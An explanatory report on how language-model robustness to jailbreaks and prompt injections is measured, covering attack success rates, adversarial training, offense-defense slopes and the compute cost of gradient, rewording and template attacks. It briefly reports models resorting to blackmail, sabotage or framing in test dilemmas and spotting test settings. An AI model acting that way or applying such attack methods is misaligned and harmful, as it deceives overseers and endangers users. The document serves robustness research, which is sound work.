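# Measuring language model robustness as a function of attack and defense optimization

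## What attacks, defenses and success rates are

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but people keep finding inputs that get the models to answer anyway. A model's robustness is how well it holds up against such inputs. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of tested harmful goals for which a judge decided that the attack had worked. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. If an attack works on 80 of 200 goals, the ASR is 40%. The ASR depends on the model, but also on how hard the attacker tried, how the developer trained the model, who judged the responses and which goals were tested.

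### From raw text to a model that refuses

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. When the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but doesn't consistently answer or refuse questions. It also reproduces the patterns in its data, including misinformation and abuse, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

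Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model pairs of a prompt and a good response and trains it to predict the response. Preference training uses comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly, using the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. When a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can use that rule instead of a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable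 rewards.

Safety training takes place within several training stages rather than in a separate one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers also build safety training into the preference pairs and rewards, and it can start before fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on synthetic documents about how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the documents.

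The amount of safety training is a poor guide to its effect, because the training data can differ in kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had found in its own models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of similar dilemmas, in which the model always behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the model advised users who faced dilemmas but faced none itself, did equally well. A plot of misbehavior against tokens of safety training would therefore show a different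 curve for each of these datasets.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, if a developer trains a model never to swear and a user rewords a request until the model swears, the reworded request is a mild jailbreak.

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. Applications give a model both instructions to follow and text to process, and models do not reliably keep the two apart, so an attacker's text can override the instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, gives the example of a shop's support bot that ends up recommending a competitor. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains the indirect form, in which the attacker, without messaging the model directly, plants text in a web page, email or document that an agent (a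 model with tools such as a browser) reads while working.

Papers distinguish jailbreaks from injections differently. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead calls an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer and an injection when a third party works against the user. If a customer types the text that makes the support bot praise a competitor, the attack is an injection under *SoK*'s definition but closer to a jailbreak under the second. For measurement, the more important difference is what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds when forbidden content appears, whereas an injection succeeds when the system carries out the attacker's task, which may look innocent, such as forwarding an email. A model could refuse every request for weapon instructions and still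 follow instructions on a web page to forward private mail, so a low ASR for jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model resists injections.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box attackers have access to the model's design, weights and internal states, as anyone does who downloads an open-weight model. They can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to guide an automated search. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish those who also receive the model's probabilities for each possible next token from those who receive only the finished text. More access does not always produce a better attack. Text is made of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable enough to recommend searching over wordings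 instead.

### Defenses and over-refusal

In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model, collects the attacks that work, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and repeats the process. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used rounds of 1,000 examples each, which makes it easy to measure how much of this training a model has had. The method came from image recognition, where researchers could specify what the training had to cover: every change to a picture below a certain size. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that text has no such bound, since any input might draw out a harmful answer. The developer therefore trains on the attacks it found and hopes the model will also resist the rest.

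A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's prompt or the model's reply and blocks what looks harmful. Adding a filter can lower the ASR of a system without changing the underlying model's weights, so the distinction between a model and a system matters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

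Either defense can cause over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Xue and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and a model that learns to refuse in response to that wording will refuse harmless requests that contain it. Researchers measure over-refusal with separate sets of harmless prompts that sound risky; *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench. An ASR is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything scores 0%, the best possible ASR.

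### One evaluation from start to finish

A tester who wants a single number for a chat model might start with 200 written requests that the model should refuse. The number will depend on which requests the tester uses, since a list full of requests for insults will give a different result from a list about weapons. The tester must also decide what to do with requests that the model grants without any attack. Howe and colleagues score only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, because a model that fails without one may lack the ability to get the case right.

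Next, the attack turns each request into a new prompt. The tester chooses a class of attack, a level of access and a number of attempts per goal. The tester also chooses whether to develop the attack on this model or reuse one developed on another model, and whether to revise it when it fails.

The prompts then go to the model, which runs under settings that are easy to overlook: the system prompt (the application operator's standing instructions), the temperature (how random the word choice is), the maximum reply length, and any filters.

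A judge marks each response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Early studies searched the text for stock phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge, such as GPT-4o, which Howe and colleagues used for their harmful questions. Judges make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues note that many count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful.

Last comes the arithmetic. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation for these steps, and with one attempt per goal the result is

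$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ harmful requests, $\tau$ is the attack that rewrites it, $L$ is the target running under settings $\phi$, and $J$ is the judge. The tester chooses all of these. When there are several responses per request, the tester also chooses whether one successful response among them is enough or whether only one response counts.

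Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the judge $J$ from an ideal standard $s$, a perfectly reliable ruling on whether a response breaks the rules. The tester wants to know $s$ but observes only $J$. The standard can also be badly chosen. They note that defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" would be precise but have no bearing on safety.

### Whether more training keeps helping

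People disagree about whether further safety training keeps making a model harder to attack or stops helping at some point. Some expect good values to need little training and to become reliable early. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple interventions are very effective, and that the blackmail-type behavior described above has stayed at essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small share of examples of honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary training. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations and was harder to push into harmful behavior. Others expect robustness to need ever more work. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment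 and Against Alignment by Default* argues that "don't help people cause serious harm" is about as simple and well-documented a rule as a model could learn, yet new jailbreaks have followed every patch. That argument considers whether jailbreaks exist but not how hard they are to find, so a jailbreak that takes a hundred times as long to find as last year's counts the same. The natural evidence would be a scaling curve that plots robustness against defense effort. Researchers have scaling curves for capability, but Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, finds no comparable law for alignment, and the scattered results on model size conflict. In one study, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while in another, robustness to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Any robustness curve would also be built from ASRs, or from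 figures computed from them, so it would depend on the tester's choices.

Large drops in ASR are easy to find but harder to interpret. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a safety dataset of 40,000 examples cut the rate from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and that 700 selected examples worked about as well.

A developer tests its model and reports that attacks succeeded on 40% of harmful goals. After more safety training, it tests the model again and reports 5%.

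The model may well have become more robust. But the same two numbers could also come about in other ways:

- The tester reused an attack from the first round, and the new training happened to cover it. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defenses, most with reported rates near zero, and got above 90% against most of them once they fitted the attack to the defense.
- The second attack had fewer attempts, less computation or less access to the model.
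- The training data resembled the test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on dilemmas like those in their evaluation, the measured rate fell, but misalignment in separate automated audits did not.
- The model now refuses more of everything, harmless requests included.
- The developer added a filter, and the improvement belongs to the filter. If the filter works much like the judge, it will block exactly the responses that the judge would have caught and let through the ones that the judge misses.
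- The judge changed. Or it stayed the same and had been counting harmless replies as successes, which the new model no longer gives because it refuses outright.
- The model lost ability along the way, and now complies with answers too poor to count as harmful.
- The list of goals or the settings differed between the two tests.
- The model picked up signs that it was in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to tell test settings from real use, in which case the 5% may not hold outside the test.

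## Robustness as a function of attack effort and defense effort

The ASR depends on the effort of both the attacker and the developer. Let the risk $R(A,D)$ be the expected ASR when the attacker puts effort $A$ into each goal and the developer has put effort $D$ into the defense. The plot of $R$ against $A$ and $D$ is a surface that rises with attack effort and, provided that the training works, falls with defense effort.

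Comparing robustness across effort levels only makes sense if everything else stays fixed. The goals, the attacker's access, the judge and the model's usefulness on ordinary requests must be the same at every point. Holding usefulness fixed rules out lowering the ASR through over-refusal. Effort also has to refer to a particular method. Random guessing and guided search are very different attacks even when each uses a trillion operations, and effort is hard to compare across unlike attacks. Each combination of an attack method and a training recipe therefore has its own surface. Real attackers can choose their method, so a developer should ultimately care about the attack that succeeds with the least effort.

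A single ASR is one point on one such surface, so two models can have similar ASRs at that point and differ elsewhere. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight chat models. In one attack, a second language model rewords a request after each failure. Within ten attempts, this attack succeeded on 99% of goals against the model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 97% against the model with 7 billion. But reaching a 50% success rate took an average of 15.5 trillion arithmetic operations per goal against the smaller model and 38.9 trillion against the larger one, 2.5 times as many.

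We can compare the attack effort needed at different levels of defense effort by fixing a level of risk $r$, such as 2% or 50%. The points where $R(A,D)=r$ form a curve of constant risk, like a contour line on a map. If extra attack effort always raises the success rate, each amount of defense effort has exactly one point on the curve. The attack effort at that point, $A_r(D)$, is the effort needed to reach risk $r$. Security engineers have long rated other computer systems this way, by the work an attacker must do to break them.

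The steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes is the offense-defense slope:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{d}\log A_r(D)}{\mathrm{d}\log D}$$

If $s=1$, doubling the defense effort doubles the effort an attack requires. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, doubling the defense effort increases the attack effort but less than doubles it. At $s=0$, extra defense effort has no effect, and below 0 it reduces the effort an attack requires. Because the slope compares proportional changes, it is the same in dollars as in operations if the price per operation is constant. It also doesn't measure absolute amounts, so a developer could have a slope of 1 and still spend a million times as much as the attacker.

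### Three meanings of saturation

People use the word saturation for three different findings.

When researchers say that robustness has plateaued, they often mean that the attack success rate (ASR) has stopped falling at one attack budget. For example, in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, researchers put small language models through 30 rounds of adversarial training and plotted the ASR after each round. Models of different sizes seemed to plateau at different levels, with larger models ending up more robust. The researchers cautioned that an ASR has little room to move near 0% or 100%. They also noted that each round takes more compute on a larger model, so the small models would have needed many more rounds for a comparison at equal compute.

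Others mean that more attack effort stops helping the attacker. This is good news for the developer, and it concerns the attack-effort axis of the surface, not the defense-effort axis. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a gradient-guided attack for up to ten steps against one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it succeeded on only 31% of goals. If the success rate had leveled off there, more steps would not help the attacker, but ten steps are too few to tell. Even if it had leveled off, we would not know whether more training could lower the 31%.

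Finally, saturation can mean that the cost to a fixed risk stops rising however much the developer adds to the defense. This meaning fits the question of whether further training stops making a model more robust, and a little calculus shows why an ASR at one budget can't replace it. Along a curve of constant risk,

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}A}{\mathrm{d}D} = -\,\frac{\partial R/\partial D}{\partial R/\partial A}$$

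The ratio divides the change in ASR from a little more defense effort by the change from a little more attack effort. When ASR is close to zero, both changes are tiny, so a plot of ASR against training looks flat. But the ratio, which is the extra attack effort needed to offset each extra unit of defense effort, can be as large as it was when ASR was higher.

Measuring the attack effort needed to reach a fixed risk $r$ has weaknesses too. If the attack never reaches $r$, the tester learns only that the required effort exceeds the budget, which Ehghaghi and colleagues record as infinite effort. The result also depends on the choice of $r$. Suppose that no amount of this training fixes 3% of the goals, but that training keeps making the rest harder to achieve. The effort needed to reach 50% will keep rising while the effort needed to reach 2% stays the same. A developer worried about rare but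 severe failures would call that saturation, while one worried about typical misuse might not, so reporting both measurements is useful.

### A toy example

Suppose that an attacker who spends $A$ succeeds with probability

$$R(A,D)=\frac{A}{A+A_{50}(D)}$$

where $A_{50}(D)$ is the cost to a 50% success rate. Suppose also that this cost grows as the square root of the defense effort, $A_{50}(D)=100\sqrt{D}$. Doubling the defense then raises the cost of an attack by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. To double the attacker's cost, the developer has to spend four times as much.

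The attacker has the advantage when both sides increase their effort at the same rate. At $D=1$ and $A=10$, the ASR is about 9%. After both sides double their effort ten times, the developer's effort is 1,024 times as large, but the attack effort needed for a 50% ASR has risen only 32-fold, and the ASR is 76%. Defense still helps at this level. Each doubling of defense effort raises the attack effort needed for a 50% ASR by the same 41%, so an attacker whose effort stays fixed succeeds less and less often.

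Now compare a second model whose cost to 50% levels off, following $A_{50}(D)=1100D/(D+10)$. The numbers make the two models agree at first.

| Defense effort | Square root: cost to 50% | Square root: ASR at $A=10$ | Leveling off: cost to 50% | Leveling off: ASR at $A=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.1% | 100 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,099 | 0.9% |
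| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 1,100 | 0.9% |

A tester with 200 goals and a budget of 10 would expect about 18 successes against either model in the first row and about 2 against either model in the second. In the last row, the tester would expect none against the first model and about 2 against the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both plots of ASR would show a steep drop followed by a nearly flat line. The cost to 50% differs by a factor of 91 in the last row, but to detect this the tester would have to allow 100,000 units per attack instead of 10.

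The example also shows why saturation should be judged by whether the slope falls toward zero as defense effort grows, rather than by whether it is below 1. In the second model, the slope averages 0.5 between the first and second rows, 0.02 between the second and third, and almost zero between the third and fourth. A single straight line fitted to all the points on logarithmic axes would hide this decline because it has only one slope.

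### What Howe and colleagues measured

*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest measurements of such curves. The researchers expanded and retitled the study for the ICML conference in 2025. They mostly used Pythia, a family of open models made for research. These models were all trained in the same way on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that outputs text with one that outputs one of two labels. The resulting classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The expanded study added Qwen2.5 models.

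The researchers trained the models on six classification tasks. In four of them, the models judged whether an email is spam, whether a movie review is positive (the IMDB task), which of two chatbot dialogues is more helpful, and which is more harmless. The other two were simple artificial tests of whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Success is easy to judge in classification because an attack works if the model was right before it and wrong after it. The only free-text task was StrongREJECT, a set of requests for harmful help, which the researchers gave to the Qwen2.5 models.

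All three attack algorithms add a short string of tokens to the input. RandomToken tries random strings and does not need access to the model's internals. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a white-box search that uses gradients, and each of its steps takes far more compute. BEAST is a faster and weaker search that does not use gradients.

Howe and colleagues measured effort by counting passes through the model. Processing $T$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NT$ operations, and computing the gradients takes about $4NT$ more. They then divided the attacker's total by the computation used to pretrain the same model. Since pretraining computation is proportional to size in the Pythia family, a given number of attack steps is the same fraction for every Pythia model. The fractions for Qwen2.5 are rougher because its developer hasn't published how many tokens each size was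 trained on.

#### Models without adversarial training

Model size alone was an unreliable defense. On the IMDB task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Even these trends depended on choosing a suitable number of attack steps for each task (ten for some and two for others), because with more steps the ASR rose to nearly 100% for every model. The earlier FAR.AI report found that chance, such as which late pretraining checkpoint the researchers started from, could affect robustness more than a twofold and sometimes a tenfold difference in size.

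Attack effort had a much more regular effect. On most tasks the ASR followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{R}{1-R}=\alpha\log_{10}A+b$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $b$ for each model. While the ASR is low, this means that it grows as a power of the attack effort, $R\approx 10^{b}A^{\alpha}$. (The toy example has the same form with $\alpha=1$.) Larger models usually had a smaller $\alpha$, so an attacker gained less from each doubling of effort.

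#### Adversarial training

In each round of training, the researchers attacked 200 examples with GCG and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing clean ones with attacked ones from the pool and favoring attacked examples that were recent or hard for the model. They increased the attack from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, and report that without this increase it hardly ever succeeds in later rounds. A developer who kept the training attack constant would probably see robustness stop improving, because the model would have nothing new to learn from, and could wrongly conclude that the model can't become more robust.

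On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of all sizes. The plateaus in the earlier FAR.AI report therefore seem to reflect those particular runs more than a limit on what small models can learn, although the two sets of tests used different attack strengths. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Adversarial training also required far less computation than making the model bigger. In the 2024 version of the study, using about 30 times as much pretraining computation reduced the ASR on the IMDB task from 99% to 15%, whereas adversarial training that used less than 2% of the pretraining computation reduced it from 95% to 2%.

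Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness but more computation overall, because each attack and training step takes more computation on a larger model. Canale later quantified this in a preregistered reanalysis of the public data. For Pythia models on the spam task, the number of examples needed to get the ASR under 10% shrank with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$, while the computation grew as $N^{0.60}$. A model ten times larger would need about 60% fewer examples and four times the computation. Which matters more depends on whether the developer is limited by examples or by computation. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce and a large model is an advantage.

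#### The offense-defense slope

Howe and colleagues drew curves of constant risk, at an ASR of 2%, that plotted the computation needed to attack a single input against the computation used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks to train on. Every slope was below 1, so for a model of a given size, doubling the adversarial training meant that the attacker needed more computation, but less than twice as much. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a kind of attack that the training had not covered. In the 2024 version, the researchers described some tasks and model sizes as roughly even and others as favoring the attacker.

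In absolute terms the gap is much wider. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the study's authors, said that defense took "orders of magnitude more compute" than attack and called the balance "very offense dominated". That comparison is between the compute for all of the training and the compute for attacking one input. A developer trains the model once, while attackers must use more compute for each new input, so a defense that takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack could still be worthwhile if it stops a million attacks, but not if a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

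The evidence from these experiments mostly suggests that robustness does not saturate within the range tested. More training kept raising the effort needed for the kind of attack used in training. However, the trend lines are straight and could hide a gradual leveling off, so ruling that out would require the slope for the last few rounds separately.

### Robustness against attacks outside the training

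Howe and colleagues also tested their models against attacks that differed from those used in training. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against a GCG attack with twice as many steps. It also protected them against BEAST, where the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

Training on a weak attack and testing on a strong one gave a different result. Small models trained against RandomToken improved somewhat against GCG, from an ASR above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less. The researchers suspect that the small models learned a simple trick, such as ignoring odd strings at the end, and that larger models needed to learn something more sophisticated. The earlier FAR.AI report had found the opposite, with only the larger models benefiting. It tested with a much shorter GCG attack (10 steps, against 128 in later evaluations), so the two results may apply to different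 levels of attack effort. Canale's reanalysis found that no model trained against RandomToken got below 10% ASR against the 128-step attack, at any size or on any of the four tasks in the data. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The compute needed to reach 10% therefore can't be determined within the measured range, although the same models reached that target when they trained on GCG.

The most informative tests moved the attack string, which had always been at the end of the input during training. When the researchers placed it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or leveled off. When they placed it at the start, which seems a small change to a person, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. This attack takes a lot of compute, so they tested it with only one random seed.

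Whether robustness saturates can therefore depend on which attacks the tester allows. Suppose that training keeps increasing the effort needed to find attack strings at the end of the prompt, but not at the beginning. If the tester allows only strings at the end, the effort needed to reach a 2% risk keeps rising. But an attacker who is free to choose will switch to the beginning as soon as that takes less effort, and from then on more of the same training doesn't make the model harder to attack. Training on strings at the beginning too might make the required effort rise again until attackers found another gap.

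### Whether defense could win at larger scale

A slope below 1 describes a single model that gets more and more adversarial training. Howe and colleagues point out that developers can also train a larger model, and that adversarial training was more effective on larger models in their experiments. They argue that if this trend continues, attack will eventually take more effort than defense. Gleave was less hopeful in a talk a few months earlier, saying that the balance didn't change much with scale because larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting.

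The prediction holds only if the trend continues far beyond the model sizes tested. Canale's numbers allow a rough estimate of how far. A GCG attack with a fixed number of steps uses compute proportional to $N$, while the training compute needed to hold that attack's success rate at 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, so the ratio of defense compute to attack compute shrinks as $N^{-0.40}$. Closing a tenfold gap would then take a model about 300 times larger, and closing a hundredfold gap would take one about 100,000 times larger. The largest model in Canale's analysis has 2.6 billion parameters, so starting from there, a hundredfold gap would close at 260 trillion parameters. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the exponent 0.60 runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so closing a tenfold gap could take a model anywhere from about 50 to about 35,000 times larger.

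The exponent itself may also be unreliable. Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, raising the attack strength from 8 to 64 steps in both cases. Canale notes that this probably made the small models seem to need more effort to defend than they do, which would make the trend with size look too favorable. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but those four sizes gave an interval from -0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

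Canale also proves that a line fitted to small models will underestimate the computation needed to fix large ones if the total is a sum over several weaknesses, each requiring computation that grows with model size at its own rate. The slow-growing terms can make up most of the total for small models, but the fastest-growing term always does for large enough ones. The spam data give only weak evidence of such an upward bend ($p=0.06$). Canale saw it more clearly in a separate pilot without attacks, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. There, the computation needed to correct risky answers to questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions grew as $N^{0.48}$ across all sizes, but the local exponent near the largest size was about 1, meaning that the computation grew as fast as the model. If adversarial robustness behaved the same way, the advantage of scale would fade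 at the large sizes where the prediction relies on it.

Another premise is that larger models take more computation to attack. In the Pythia family, larger models took more attack steps to break. In the Qwen2.5 family, the number of steps was similar across sizes, and larger models took more computation to attack mostly because each step did. Ehghaghi and colleagues found something similar in the chat versions of Qwen2.5. With a gradient-guided attack, reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion one, but the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, which accounts for most of the difference. For a low-computation attack that wraps requests in templates, the computation rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker might also avoid the extra computation by developing the attack on another model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried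 this against Qwen3-8B, it worked on 15% of goals, so for now this approach has a much lower success rate than attacking the model directly.

Attackers would also have to use only the kinds of attack that the training covered. The defense's failure against strings at the start of the prompt shows how easily attackers can get around it with other kinds, and no increase in model size within the tested range fixed this failure. Still larger models might generalize to such attacks, as Howe and colleagues suggest when they describe generalization to new kinds of attack as having its own scaling curve.

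The researchers list further limits. Nearly all of their results are for classifiers. These results matter because filters are classifiers, but a chat model can fail in many more ways than choosing the wrong one of two labels. They describe their first results with free text as similar. They also tested only one kind of defense, which could make the defender's prospects look worse or better than they are. Methods that search for weaknesses in a model's internal states use less compute than GCG and might change the slopes in the defender's favor, and developers usually combine training with filters.

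Neither later study repeated the experiment. Canale reanalyzed the same training runs, and Ehghaghi and colleagues compared chat models trained by others, without varying the amount of adversarial training. The attackers' advantage at a fixed model size, which Howe and colleagues measured in two model families, is better supported than the prediction that scale will reverse it.

### Other kinds of defense effort

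Adversarial training is easy to put on an axis because its rounds are so alike, but other training is less uniform. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the template attack to test Tulu 3 after each stage of its post-training. The attack needed 9 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate against the base model and 52 trillion after supervised fine-tuning. The number then fell to 41 trillion after direct preference optimization and 26 trillion after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If all post-training counted as defense effort, the slope after supervised fine-tuning would be negative. But much of that training serves other purposes, and it can erode resistance built up earlier. A fair measure of $D$ should count only the developer's effort to make the model resist attacks, and hold the rest of the training constant.

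Safety training can make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had undergone extra reinforcement learning for safety. The compute needed to reach a 50% attack success rate (ASR) rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations for the attack that rewords requests, and from 21 to 25 trillion for the template attack. However, the ASR of the gradient-guided attack rose from 36% to 67%. The template attack needed the least compute of the three both before and after the extra training, so the training raised the minimum compute for a 50% ASR by only about 16%.

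Developers can also defend a model by letting it use more computation when it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before they reply. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, measured as prompt length, number of attempts or number of instructions planted on a web page. This gives a risk surface in which $D$ is the amount of reasoning, with no adversarial training added for these tasks. In many cases the ASR fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

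The clearest improvements came on tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as doing a sum while ignoring a planted message. The ASR did not always fall on requests for harmful help, because attackers could often word a request so that it was unclear whether answering broke the rules. Even human graders disagreed about such cases. This kind of plateau occurs because the rule is vague, so more reasoning or a stronger model would not necessarily remove it. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could target the defense with inputs that make the model reason less, in which case the developer no longer fully controls the defense effort $D$.

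The benefit of one kind of defense effort can also depend on another. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports how many steps an attacker needed against models that take both images and text, at several levels of computation per answer. When the attacker could change the image substantially, extra computation did little for a model whose image component had received only light adversarial training. Extra computation did help such a model when the attacked images stayed closer to what it had seen in training. A developer who tested a model with too little adversarial training might conclude that more computation had stopped helping, when a little more of that training would have made it useful.

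## How attack effort is counted

Testers count attack effort in attempts, computation, money, elapsed time or expert hours, and the same attack can look easy in one unit and hard in another. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed every attack up to ten steps, but the amount of computation per step varied widely between attacks. Against the base version of Tulu 3, reaching a 50% success rate took 9 trillion operations with ready-made templates and 59 trillion with a gradient-guided search.

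| Unit | Useful for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Limits that a provider can enforce, such as messages per account | How long and elaborate each attempt is |
| Computation | Comparing automated attacks across different hardware | Human skill, and the difficulty of getting access to the weights |
| Money | Adding up unlike expenses | Anything without a price tag, which often includes labor and tools |
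| Elapsed time | Judging whether the developer could respond before the attack works | How many people or chips worked in parallel |
| Expert hours | Attacks that people devise by hand | Differences in skill and in what the experts already knew |

None of these units includes the research behind an attack unless the tester adds it. Someone who runs a published attack for ten steps counts those steps but not the months its inventors spent developing it. This is fair for estimating the next attacker's effort, since that attacker can also reuse the research. But it is misleading if a new defense blocks every published attack, because someone then has to do new research.

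Reuse matters just as much, because an attack that costs $F$ to develop and $v$ per use has an average cost of $F/k+v$ over $k$ goals. If development costs \$10,000 and each use costs 10 cents, an attacker with one goal pays \$10,000.10, while an attacker with 10,000 goals pays \$1.10 per goal. Someone who copies the finished attack from a forum pays 10 cents. The average cost is the natural figure for spam or fraud. An attacker who wants a single set of weapon instructions has to pay the full development cost, unless someone else has already paid it.

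### Work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. A lock with three digits has 1,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them in order needs about 500 attempts on average. A fourth digit raises this to about 5,000. By convention, engineers assume that the thief knows how the lock works and lacks only the combination. Under this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, keeping the design secret does not count toward the work factor.

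The work factor of a lock can be calculated, as long as nobody finds a flaw in the mechanism, but a language model's cannot, because nobody can list all the inputs that might work. A tester can only measure how much effort known attacks take. Developers would much rather have a lower limit on the true work factor, but this measurement gives an upper limit, because an attack the tester didn't try might take less effort.

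### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea of a work factor to language models and measure it in computation. They use this unit because the number of operations in an attack doesn't depend on the hardware, while the attack's running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the chip and the software.

The accounting uses the same approximation as Howe and colleagues, about $2NL$ operations for one forward pass of $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters. One step of an attack then takes

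$$c=\underbrace{2N_M L_{\text{gen}}}_{\text{target's reply}}+\underbrace{2N_J L_J}_{\text{judge}}+\underbrace{2N_A L_A}_{\text{attacker model}}+\underbrace{131\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}}_{\text{gradient search}}$$

The subscripts $M$, $J$ and $A$ stand for the target model, the judge and the attacker model, which rewords requests. Every attack includes the terms for the target and the judge. The rewording attack adds a term for the attacker model, while the gradient-guided attack adds one for its search. Each search step tries 128 candidate strings on the target and computes one gradient, which the researchers count as three forward passes.

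The attacks differ widely in how much computation each step takes. Suppose the target has 10 billion parameters and writes 200-token replies. Each reply takes $2\times10^{10}\times200$ operations, or 4 trillion. A judge with 5 billion parameters that reads 500 tokens adds 5 trillion, so a step of the template attack takes 9 trillion. A rewording step also uses an attacker model, which adds 6 trillion if it has 5 billion parameters and handles 600 tokens, for a total of 15 trillion. With a 100-token input, the gradient search adds 262 trillion to the template step's 9 trillion, so a gradient-guided step takes 271 trillion, about 30 times as much as a template step.

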